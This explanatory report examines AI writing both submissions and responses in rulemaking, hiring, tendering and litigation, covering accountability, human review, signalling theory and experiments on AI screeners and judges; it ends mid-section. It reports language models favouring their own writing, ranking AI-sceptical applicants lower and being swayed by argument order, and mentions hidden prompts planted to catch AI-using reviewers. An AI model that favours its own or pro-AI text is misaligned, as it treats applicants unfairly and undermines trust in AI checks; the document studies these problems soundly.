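# When AI writes both the submissions and the responses: accountability and human judgment in rulemaking, hiring, procurement and the courts

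## How submissions and responses work, and what changes when AI writes both

Justin Ubert, a division chief at the US Federal Transit Administration, predicted on a panel at a federal technology summit that people in government will end up supervising "AI-to-AI interactions". He also noted that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. The news organisation ProPublica reported the prediction in January 2026, and Ubert declined to discuss it with ProPublica on the record. His agency is part of the Department of Transportation, which was then planning to draft regulations with AI.

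The interactions this report covers are mostly exchanges of documents. Someone sends an institution a submission (a public comment, job application, bid or court filing), and the institution produces a response (a summary, score, reply, decision or order). Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write either. When they write both, an exchange can be completed without anyone reading it closely, and it becomes unclear who would notice a mistake and who would be accountable for it.

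### Four processes that run on written exchange

Rulemaking, hiring, public tendering and litigation have different purposes but a similar structure. An institution announces that it will accept documents, often from people it has never met. A reader considers these documents, out of legal duty or self-interest, and the institution makes a decision that somebody may dislike. The processes differ in what the reader needs from the documents and in what people who are unhappy with the decision can do afterwards.

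Under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), a US federal agency that wants to issue a regulation must generally publish its proposal and let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments". It must then consider the relevant material and include a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final version. A good comment gives the agency facts it lacks, such as what a requirement would cost a small firm, or points out a flaw in its reasoning. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments from the past decade and estimated that about 30% of commenters bring specialised knowledge. When a comment matched a provision that the agency later changed, the agency had taken the commenter's wording directly into the rule in 11% of cases. For provisions that the agency later added, the figure was 26%. Language models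 did most of the labelling behind these figures, though human annotators who checked samples found it 95% accurate.

Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials whose jobs included reading and answering comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require an agency to weigh the number of comments it receives. The substance of each distinct argument is what counts. People harmed by a rule can sue the agency, and courts have read the Act as requiring agencies to explain their rules and address significant comments.

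Employers cannot observe an applicant's ability directly, so they rely on the job application as evidence of it. The effort of writing a good application used to be part of that evidence. Employers read applications in their own interest and in most cases owe applicants no reply. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reasons and know almost nothing about the people who did better, which leaves them in a weak position. Discrimination law gives some of them grounds for complaint. In the UK, someone rejected by software alone can also ask for a person to review the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, describes this right in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making).

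In public tendering, the submission is an offer. A bidder names a price and promises to deliver something, and the buyer's acceptance turns that promise into a contract. The buyer has to judge bids by criteria it has announced, and a losing bidder, who may well have lawyers and a lot of money at stake, can challenge the award.

A court filing presents arguments and cites evidence and earlier cases that the judge can look up. The opposing side reads the filing to find fault with it, and the losing party can usually appeal. In hiring, by contrast, there may be no one trying to find mistakes in how a job application was screened.

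Institutions have their own reasons to want help reading submissions. On regulations.gov, the main US website for comments, Marcum and Paine counted an average of about 46,000 published rulemaking comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Much of that growth came before chatbots could write a usable comment, so AI cannot be the main cause. AI-written submissions are therefore arriving at institutions already short of readers. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a recent change to the US limit on fine particles in the air. The agency spent three years changing one number, processed 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. At one minute per comment, one official would need nearly six working years to read them all, although duplicates from organised campaigns usually shorten the job.

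### Accountability and the correction of errors

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, complained in 2007 that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* proposed a narrower meaning that has since become standard. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

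This definition excludes transparency and participation, which people often substitute for accountability. An agency might publish the name of the model that sorts its comments, along with every prompt, and still face no forum with the standing to question the result. Inviting comments lets people influence a decision in advance, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards. Notice and comment produces accountability only because the agency must later defend its rule, sometimes before a judge. Someone must also be identifiable as the rule's defender. Caputo treats this as a precondition because overseers cannot review or sanction an action that they cannot attribute to an official or an institution.

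Error correction means that somebody notices a wrong statement or decision and gets it changed, ideally before it does harm. For example, a furniture firm might bid to supply a government office with 1,000 chairs at $12.50 each, for a total of $125,000. The contracting officer, who handles the purchase, multiplies the two figures and gets $12,500. Either the total is wrong or the unit price has a misplaced decimal point. The second is more likely, because decent office chairs cost more than $12.50.

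Under *14.407-1 General* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, she must examine all bids for mistakes. If she suspects one, she must point it out to the bidder and ask for verification before making the award. A misplaced decimal point is the first example in FAR's *14.407-2 Apparent clerical mistakes*. She may correct it only after the bidder has confirmed what it meant, and she attaches the confirmation to the original bid. Knowingly accepting a mistaken bid creates no binding contract, a rule restated in *Correction of Apparent Clerical Mistakes in Bids*, an older decision of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit body that also hears bid disputes.

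The firm has now committed itself to $125 a chair, and the officer's query is on file. If she had noticed the mistake and said nothing, her office would have had no enforceable contract and she would have had to explain why. If the firm's software had drafted the bid and the buyer's software had scored it, a scoring tool that compared only unit prices could have ranked the firm first. The officer's query would then have been the only outside check, meaning a test against something that neither side's AI produced, and only if a person at the firm looked up the real price before replying.

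### The AI-to-AI loop and its degrees

An AI-to-AI loop is an exchange in which AI produces the substance of both the submission and the response, and no person works through either. A program that only fixes a letter's grammar has not produced its substance. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, draws this line for peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. A reviewer may use AI to polish criticisms she worked out herself, but she hands over the judgment if she submits criticisms that a model generated and that she could not defend if asked. Ye calls the result "unowned judgment", an evaluation or decision that nobody is prepared to stand behind.

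Most real exchanges fall short of a full loop, and it helps to distinguish them by degree.

In some cases, only the submitter may use AI. For example, a resident asks a chatbot to write a comment on a proposed rule, and an agency analyst reads it and writes the reply. The analyst may waste an afternoon on facts the chatbot made up, but a person is still there to discover that they are false.

AI may instead be used only on the responding side. For example, someone might spend a weekend on a job application that software scores and rejects within seconds, without anyone reading it.

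A person can still make the decision when both sides use AI. For example, an official might receive an AI-written summary of an AI-written bid, then read the bid itself, compare it with the others and reach her own view. Much of what she read was written by AI, but the exchange is not a loop, because she assessed the bid herself.

The official may instead only sign, receiving the same summary of the same bid and approving the recommendation at the bottom. This is a full loop even though a human name appears on the decision. Staff at the Department of Transportation have worried about drifting into a similar role. One told ProPublica that, in the department's vision of rulemaking, "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

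Records can look the same whether a person makes a decision or only signs it, and institutions can be mistaken about which is happening. In a March 2026 report, the ICO examined hiring tools that score applicants for "fit". The report draws on the regulator's dealings with over 30 employers, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most employers believed that the tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. According to the report's chapter on human review, *Meaningful human involvement*, managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates at all.

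In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review everybody, but in practice she studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the red candidates received a solely automated decision, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager, using the same software, gave the green candidates' answers a real reading. The degree of a loop can therefore vary between exchanges in the same system, so an institution cannot establish it by describing the system in general terms.

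The ICO's findings concern employers and do not establish how many of the rejected candidates had used AI themselves. Most of the available evidence similarly covers only one side, and cases in which AI wrote both the submission and the response are still rarely documented. In rulemaking, Spangher and colleagues observe that language models are beginning to help citizens write comments and agencies analyse them, and they count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI tools on comments. AI is therefore in use on both sides, but this evidence does not show that an AI-written comment has received an AI-written answer without anyone reading either.

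It is hard to tell how often AI writes both the submission and the response, partly because a finished document seldom shows how its author produced it, and authors have reasons not to say. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists used AI widely but hesitated to tell colleagues, for fear of seeming lazy or careless. If applicants and officials do the same, AI could be writing both sides more often than the record suggests. Nobody currently knows how much more often, and claims about what happens when the two sides meet often combine separate evidence about each side.

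### What makes a review meaningful

The usual remedy is to add a checkpoint, a step at which a person is assigned to examine the matter before it goes further. But the person assigned may not actually examine it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves open who is responsible. It recommends that employers record, for every stage, who can change a score, who approves any action and how a candidate can contest the data.

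Whether a checkpoint brings back a person's judgment depends on four conditions, all of which the contracting officer in the chair example met.

The reviewer needs enough time to read the submissions. A manager who has one afternoon to review 400 applications has well under a minute for each, and her authority to overrule the software makes little difference to candidates whose answers she never opens.

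She needs the submission itself and whatever evidence bears on it. Someone who sees only a summary can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it left something out. The officer could find the slipped decimal because she had both figures in front of her, and a summary that gave only the total would have hidden it.

Under the ICO's draft guidance on the UK's main data protection law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer must have the authority to change a decision and must step in before it takes effect. Helping to design the system does not count, nor do occasional spot checks, because the cases that aren't picked get no review.

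Finally, she must answer for the decision. Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", where someone has to give the reasons for a decision, stand behind it, answer objections and take charge of putting any mistakes right. These checkpoints apply Bovens's definition of accountability to an individual.

The ICO's list of criteria partly overlaps with these conditions. It includes the relevant data and the authority to change the decision, and adds that the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic and limits. It does not mention having enough time or having to answer for the result, though the omission may not be deliberate, since the ICO calls the list non-exhaustive. Even so, an employer could satisfy every item on paper and still give its managers far more applications than they can read.

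The conditions also depend on each other. Ye refers to work on "moral crumple zones", arrangements in which the nearest human is blamed despite having had little real control. An official is in this position if she must answer for a decision but had neither the time nor the papers to examine it. The public can blame her because she signed the decision, but her signature does nothing to catch the error.

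The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which a person can request after software alone has decided. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator describes recent changes to UK law as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A right of challenge can lead to a thorough review, but only for people who know that software rejected them and think objecting is worth the trouble.

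## What theory predicts: lost signals, shared errors and scarce attention

Few documented exchanges have AI on both sides, so predictions about such exchanges rest mostly on theory, some of it decades older than chatbots. Economists have studied what happens to a message when it becomes easy to send, and engineers know that two similar safety checks can fail together. These arguments depend on assumptions that fit some institutions better than others.

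### When a good application costs almost nothing

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer usually learns how productive someone is only some time after hiring them. Before hiring, the employer can look at what Spence called signals, meaning things applicants can change about themselves by spending money or time, or by enduring mental strain. His main example was education, but a carefully written application works in the same way.

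Spence's critical assumption is that the signal is easier for more capable people to send. If it is equally hard for everyone, everyone makes the same choice about sending it, and the employer cannot use it to tell them apart.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a job is worth 100 to any applicant, and the employer interviews only people whose letters show a detailed grasp of its business. Writing such a letter takes a strong candidate time and effort worth 40. A weak candidate would have to learn the business first, which brings the total to 150. If the letter secures the job, the strong candidate comes out 60 ahead. The weak candidate would lose 50 even then, so doesn't write one. The employer can therefore treat the letter as a sign of a strong candidate without checking its contents.

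Now suppose a chatbot lets either candidate produce the letter at a cost of 2. Both would gain 98 by sending it, so both do, and the employer can't tell from it which one is strong. If the cost had fallen to 2 for the strong candidate but only to 120 for the weak one, the letter would still separate them, so a lower cost alone does not destroy the signal.

In Spence's model, employers revise their beliefs as they see how their hires perform, so they would soon stop rewarding the letter and look for other evidence. That seems to have happened on the freelance platform in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), where employers gave more weight to past work and overall hiring did not measurably suffer. However, applicants with no past work cannot offer that evidence.

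Losing a signal can also save people wasted effort. In Spence's example, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2. Without signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signals, the less productive workers get 1, and the others get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education to prove themselves, so everyone ends up worse off. But these workers produce the same amount whether or not the employer can identify them. When an employer has only one post to fill, identifying the more productive candidate matters a good deal.

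In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) question whether AI must erase the difference between strong and weak applicants. They model the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort and expertise, the boost from AI, and random noise. AI's effect on that difference depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost, which measures whether experts gain more from AI than other people do.

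For example, an expert's letter might score 70 and a non-expert's 50. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's letter and 20 to the non-expert's, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. If it adds 25 to the expert's and 5 to the non-expert's, the gap grows to 40, and the employer should want everyone to use AI. A boost unrelated to expertise still makes screening worse, because it varies from person to person and adds noise. In the model, AI improves screening only if experts gain much more than non-experts, or much less. The researchers think the second case is unlikely in practice.

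They tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or business ideas. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT to improve the text. Another 801 people with relevant hiring or investing experience judged the pitches. The judges knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with and estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field.

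With ChatGPT, the language rose from roughly a final-year high-school level to a final-year college level, and the quality ratings varied less. Evaluators gave writers a 45% chance of being experts on average, with or without ChatGPT, but with it they were worse at telling which writers were the experts. Screening errors rose by 4–9%, depending on the measure, and evaluators were willing to pay about $2 more for further evidence such as a background check.

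This loss is much smaller than the one in the worked example. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance, though other measures did show a statistically clear increase. The pitches were also weak evidence to begin with. Across both conditions, evaluators put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of the pitches by experts and 32% of those by non-experts.

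The loss could be larger today because applicants, unlike the writers in the experiment, don't have to produce their own draft first, and employers seldom know for certain who used AI. But screening improved for writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the non-experts.

The design of the task may also matter. Cowgill told the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, that AI may favour weaker candidates when many people are already close to the best possible answer. A harder task with more room to excel might let the strongest candidates use AI to pull ahead. For instance, an employer could replace the cover letter with an open-ended analysis of a difficult dataset.

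Signalling theory fits hiring better than the other three processes. A bid commits the bidder to a price, however little effort went into the document. A judge can look up the cases in a brief, and a comment that gives an agency a new fact is useful whoever wrote it. The agency may still lose evidence of how much people care, which the effort of writing a comment used to provide.

### Two checks with the same blind spots

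Institutions that can no longer rely on the effort behind a document can still check its content, and software can do some of the checking. A bidder might run its bid through one program before sending it, and the buyer might run it through another on arrival. The buyer's program helps only to the extent that it catches errors the bidder's program missed.

As an illustration, suppose draft bids contain 1,000 errors, and the bidder's program and the buyer's program each miss 10% of errors. The bidder's program misses 100. If the buyer's misses are unrelated to the bidder's, the buyer's program misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of the original errors remain. But if both programs tend to miss the same errors, the buyer's program might miss 60 of the 100, and 6% of the original errors remain.

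The buyer could not discover the problem by testing its program alone. Given all 1,000 errors, the buyer's program would miss 100, including 60 that the bidder's program also missed and 40 of the 900 that the bidder's program caught. Its miss rate would also be 10% if the two programs' misses were unrelated.

The clearest example of a shared blind spot is when the same model writes a submission and evaluates it. If training made the model likely to write a false statement, that training will also affect how it evaluates the statement. Experiments have also found that models tend to rate their own writing above equally good text from other sources.

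Buying a model from a different company may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that this is because the companies train their models on much of the same public internet, fine-tune them with human feedback in similar ways and use similar architectures.

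These correlations probably exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never seen the same data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly avoids this difficulty by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer to benchmark questions they both got wrong. They often did, especially if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. One closely related pair gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so although they make fewer mistakes, those that remain may be harder for another accurate model to catch. The study does not show how often one model would miss another's errors in a bid or a brief, so the 60% in the example could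 be too high or too low.

### Why an outside check breaks the loop

A less accurate check can be more useful than a better model if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the buyer replaces its program with a phone call to someone at the bidding firm, and the call misses 30% of errors, three times the program's rate. If those misses are unrelated to those of the bidder's program, 30 of the original 1,000 errors remain, half as many as with the two similar programs.

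Scientific research is a useful comparison because AI systems can already propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed such systems and asked what determines whether a result is right. In FunSearch, a language model proposes computer programs, and a separate evaluator runs and scores them. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant checks every step, so a faulty proof fails even if it is persuasive. In some laboratories, robots carry out the proposed experiment, and the outcome depends on the chemistry.

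Other systems rely on a model's opinion. ChemCrow's developers reported that GPT-4, which they used in their chemistry agent, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Ding and colleagues rank both model opinion and human judgment in their lowest band of evidence, well below proofs and executable tests. Adding a person to the loop therefore does not by itself provide a strong check.

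Strong checks were rare among the systems examined. Of the 24 that could be classified, nine ran in a closed loop, choosing each next step from earlier results. Only one of the nine had an outside test within the loop, and that system predated agents built on language models. These counts are approximate because raters sometimes disagreed about how autonomous a system was.

Institutions have their own outside checks, which bring in information that did not come from either side's AI. A court can look up whether a cited case exists, however well written the brief is. An employer can watch an applicant do a sample of the work. Someone at a live hearing has to answer questions they may not have prepared for.

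Such checks also have limits. Finding a case in a database does not show that it supports the argument, and no one can look up how much a cleaner river is worth. A bad test can mislead too. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly.

### More submissions than anyone can read

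Even good outside checks leave some questions that someone needs time to settle. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this time constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the time needed to review each one properly and C is the reviewing time available. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some submissions or rush them all.

If an office has ten reviewers who each have 1,500 hours a year, it can review 15,000 submissions a year that take an hour each. If it now receives 10,000 a year and submissions grow by 30% a year, it will run out of time during the second year. With a fixed staff, the number of years until this happens is ln(s) / ln(1 + g), where s is capacity divided by the current workload and g is the annual growth rate, which gives about 1.5 years here.

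Doubling the staff from ten reviewers to twenty postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Each further doubling adds the same amount of time, so the next 2.6 years require another twenty reviewers. Naito concludes that institutions cannot prevent the overload by hiring if submissions keep growing by a constant percentage and staff numbers do not. They have to slow the growth of the work that reaches reviewers.

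Naito argues that persistent overload makes review nominal, meaning that officials go on approving and rejecting submissions without properly examining them. From the outside, the institution appears to work as before. Its own records may even look reassuring, because it can count only the errors it detects, and rushed reviewers detect a smaller share of them. Naito cites research on American patent examiners that provides some support for this. After promotions that cut their time per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid.

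More accurate AI does not necessarily solve the problem. If AI triples the number of applications and halves the share that are harmful but still approved, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

Overload also gives institutions a reason to let AI do the reading, so a shortage of attention can lead to an AI-to-AI loop. Naito objects that an AI reviewer can make mistakes, so someone must check its work. If another AI does the checking, its work needs checking too. As long as a person has to answer for the decision, the final check falls to someone with limited time.

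This objection assumes that a person must examine every decision. An institution could instead measure a tool's error rate on a sample and accept the tool if that rate is lower than its staff's. Naito replies that where errors do severe harm, the number of errors matters more than the rate, and the number can rise even as the rate falls. This reply is strong for drug approvals but weaker for sorting identical form letters.

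Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review without judging the quality of any submission. An institution would cap its reviewers' hours and give each verified person an allowance of submissions. It would also score each submission on things a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. In the simplest version, a submission with twice the usual number of each would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

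Submitters would have to give up time to make high-scoring submissions. In one version, someone would have to wait at an office that checks identity. With a base time of two hours and a threshold score of 1, an application scoring 8 would require 16 hours of waiting. Naito chose time over money because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people. But waiting is hard on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. Naito does not recommend the scheme as it stands, and presents it to show that a system could meet all the design's requirements at once.

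In a simulation, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. That result depends on ranges Naito assumed, including how long applicants would take to learn to game the score. If they learned within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs. The limits on submissions and reviewing hours held up better than the score.

Such limits would suit some institutions more than others. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month, and an employer can close a vacancy. But litigants have a right to go to court, and a US agency has to consider the relevant comments it receives. Agencies can group identical comments and read each argument once, but this becomes harder if AI words every copy differently.

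### Who can defend the judgment

When an institution has more decisions than its staff can examine, somebody still has to sign them, and that person may become what Madeleine Clare Elish, in her 2019 work on people and robots, called a "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use of the term, a person takes the blame, which protects the system around them. An institution that can blame the official who signed has less reason to examine why she was given 400 files to review in one afternoon.

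Ye's argument about unowned judgment provides a way to tell whether a signature reflects the signer's own judgment. A reviewer can adopt a criticism or recommendation as her own, even if AI came up with it, if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the work.

Rules against using AI test whether someone used it. ICML, a large machine learning conference, banned language models from one of its reviewing tracks in 2026. Its organisers used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the rule, and rejected hundreds of submissions connected with the suspect reviews. Ye points out that detecting a model reveals little about which judgments the reviewer had delegated to it, or whether she could have defended them.

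Ye's proposal is an argument with two illustrative cases. One difficulty in applying it is that AI can write the defence of a judgment as easily as the judgment itself, so a written justification proves little. Someone has to question the reviewer directly, preferably about a point she could not have prepared for. A judge can question a lawyer this way at a hearing, but a rejected job applicant has no similar chance to question the reviewer.

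A reviewer who takes responsibility for a judgment may still be wrong, and may sincerely defend the mistake. But other people will know whom to ask about it and can show her where she went wrong.

### How AI could make institutions easier to question

The arguments so far mostly predict harm, but easier reading and writing could also help people who find official documents hard to follow. Caputo makes this case for US agencies. He describes three earlier "settlements" between expert agencies and the courts, politicians and public who oversee them. In each, overseers who could not judge the technical substance relied heavily on records and procedures. Those procedures accumulated until government became difficult to understand. In the fourth settlement he proposes, AI would help overseers examine the substance again.

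An agency could publish a plain-language explanation of a proposed rule, with links to the underlying documents. A chatbot could tell people how the rule might affect them, then help them work out what they object to and what evidence they have. AI could group the comments by issue so the agency could respond to each group. People whose benefit claims fail could get a letter explaining which evidence was missing, instead of standard wording that cites a regulation.

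Errors might also be easier to correct when an agency uses a shared AI tool. If a court orders the agency to fix the tool, every later case improves, whereas reversing a decision by one biased official among thousands does little for anyone else. But a mistake in the tool also affects every case until someone notices it.

Caputo wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions so that such mistakes are easier to find. Under his proposal, courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems properly. He would also require new public procedures if an update to a model effectively changed the rule it applies. He thinks AI should not settle choices about values, because an apparently neutral system could hide a political decision. AI could instead show officials and the public who would gain and lose from each option.

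Caputo presents this as a possibility, and it has a weakness if similar AI handles every step. Suppose a proposed rule ends an exemption for small farm wells and the official explanation doesn't mention the change. A farmer who relies on the explanation will not object, so the AI that groups the comments will find no concern about wells. An official might then conclude that nobody minds. Links to the full text would help if people followed them, and so would a farmers' association that read the proposal itself.

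But the farmer might also have useful knowledge and struggle to express it in the language of a regulation. She would then resemble the experts from non-English-speaking countries in Cowgill's experiment, whose expertise was easier to recognise when they had ChatGPT's help. Officials will learn more from comments if AI mainly helps people like her, but her comment will be harder to find if it mainly helps people with nothing new to say sound knowledgeable about wells.

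## Experiments in which AI judges AI-written text

Theory suggests that a model may be a poor check on text like its own. Researchers can measure how poor by giving a model two texts about the same person and changing only who wrote them. Most of these experiments are about hiring, and a few are about legal arguments, public comments and teams of AI agents.

### A résumé screener's preference for its own writing

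*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before chatbots were in wide use. Each included a short summary of the person's experience and aims. The researchers removed this summary and asked a language model to write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. They did this with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama.

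Each model then acted as a screener, choosing the stronger candidate from two summaries of the same person, one by the original author and one by the model itself. It was not given the rest of the résumé, which was the same for both. The summaries appeared in random order because models sometimes favour whichever text comes first.

The bias is the share of comparisons in which the screener picks its own summary, minus the share in which it picks the human one. A screener that picks its own in 91 of 100 comparisons and the human one in 9 has a bias of 82 percentage points. A screener with no preference would have a bias of 0, and one that always picked its own would have a bias of 100.

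On this raw measure, eight of the nine models scored between 26 and 98. But a model might pick its own summary because it is better written, so the researchers used a regression to estimate what the bias would be if the two summaries were alike in length, tone, grammar and closeness to the rest of the résumé. The bias is (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1), where β comes from the regression and e^β is the odds that the screener picks its own text. For GPT-4o, β was about 2.3, which means odds of 10 to 1 and a bias of 9/11, or 82%.

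In the latest version of the study, six of the nine models had an adjusted bias of 67% to 82%. The three smallest models had much less, and one had almost none.

Because a regression can miss differences in quality that a reader would notice, the researchers also recruited 18 people online, who each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models tested this way tended to choose their own summary even where people thought the human one was better. This evidence is more convincing than the regression alone, although 18 people is a small panel and real recruiters might have judged differently.

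The preference was weaker and less consistent when both summaries came from AI. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's text over its own. The people most at risk were therefore those who wrote without AI. Having a model edit their summaries would have helped them, since most screeners also favoured their own edited version of a human summary over the original.

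To estimate the effect on shortlists, the researchers took five candidates at a time and entered each one twice, once with the human summary and once with the AI screener's. The screener chose four of the ten entries. An unbiased screener would choose two of each kind on average. Across 24 occupations, entries with the screener's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human summaries. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

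This simulation assumes that half the applicants used the same model as the employer and the other half used no AI. If nearly everyone used AI, most applicants would face the evaluating model's preferences between AI models, which are weaker and less predictable, while the few who wrote without AI would still be at a disadvantage.

Two simple remedies reduced the bias. The first was telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. This cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3-70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. The second was taking a majority vote among the screener and two small models that had shown little self-preference. This cut the bias to between 23% and 30% for all three screeners.

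Some of the vote's success may have come from adding noise. In the extreme case, the two small models would have voted at random. GPT-4o picks its own summary in 91 of 100 comparisons, and at least one of the small models would agree with it three-quarters of the time, so about 68 of those choices would stand. They would also outvote it in about 2 of the 9 comparisons where it picks the human summary. The panel would therefore pick the AI summary about 70 times and the human one about 30, which halves the bias. But random votes would also make the panel worse at recognising a good candidate, so an employer should test for that before adopting the vote.

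### Newer models and fuller applications

Newer models have replaced all nine of those screeners. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates for each job. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone or both.

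When the screeners saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters from the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those from the least favoured scored 0.53 below. Once the screeners also had the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some self-preference remained, but it was at most 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. The earlier study gave screeners only a few dozen words about each person, which probably made their preferences look more important than they would be with a full application.

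A fraction of a point can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job wrote their letters with Llama-3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference in letters. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, as it would have if everyone had used the same model.

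Measurable features of the writing explained most of the preference, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. This makes the bias easier to monitor, but it also means applicants could learn to exploit it, for instance by asking a chatbot to echo the advertisement.

Pagan and colleagues included no letters written by people, so they could not test whether newer models still prefer AI text to human text. No one seems to have repeated that comparison on 2026 models. Pagan and colleagues also understate the earlier result by describing the bias figures of 67% to 82% as the share of comparisons that the AI summary won. A bias of 82% means the AI summary won about 91% of the time.

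Newer models may even show the opposite of what older models showed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications under names associated with different races. They found that racial bias had reversed between older and newer models, and that only one of the 14 favoured names associated with White applicants.

An applicant's opinions may also affect how AI screeners rank them. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that most models ranked a résumé that expressed scepticism about AI below other versions of the same résumé. An applicant who distrusts AI might therefore be ranked lower both for writing without it and for explaining why.

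### Legal arguments and rulings

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used AI to argue and judge 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They chose appeals in which the original judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, picked a winner.

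The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had looked only at the facts and the law. But the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

Some of this is desirable, since courts hear arguments to learn from them. In another test, the researchers gave one copy of a model the arguments from the original case and another copy only the facts. The copy with the arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so the judges were responding at least partly to legal content. But a party that could afford a better model would also win more close cases, much as a party with better lawyers does now.

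It is harder to defend a judge whose decisions depend on the order of the arguments. Swapping the order reversed between 11% and 58% of decisions. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting did worst, although it had been among the least swayed by skilled advocates. The researchers suspect that it resisted persuasion because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. A court that tested only for persuadability might have chosen it as the most independent judge.

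The researchers also asked AI judges to decide a case without any arguments, then showed them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, switched sides 11% of the time when given only the new argument and 55% of the time when the conversation also included its earlier decision. Including the earlier decision made GPT-5.1 slightly less likely to switch. If an agency used the same tool to decide a complaint and then reconsider it, the complaint's chance of success could depend on whether the tool's input included its first answer, which has nothing to do with the merits.

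Experiments on AI that scores written bids are hard to find. The closest is *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), which tested three models on the exam for new members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, the body that hears disputes over public tenders. In the written part, each model drafted a ruling in a tender dispute. The official examiners marked the rulings. GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria from the examiners' documents.

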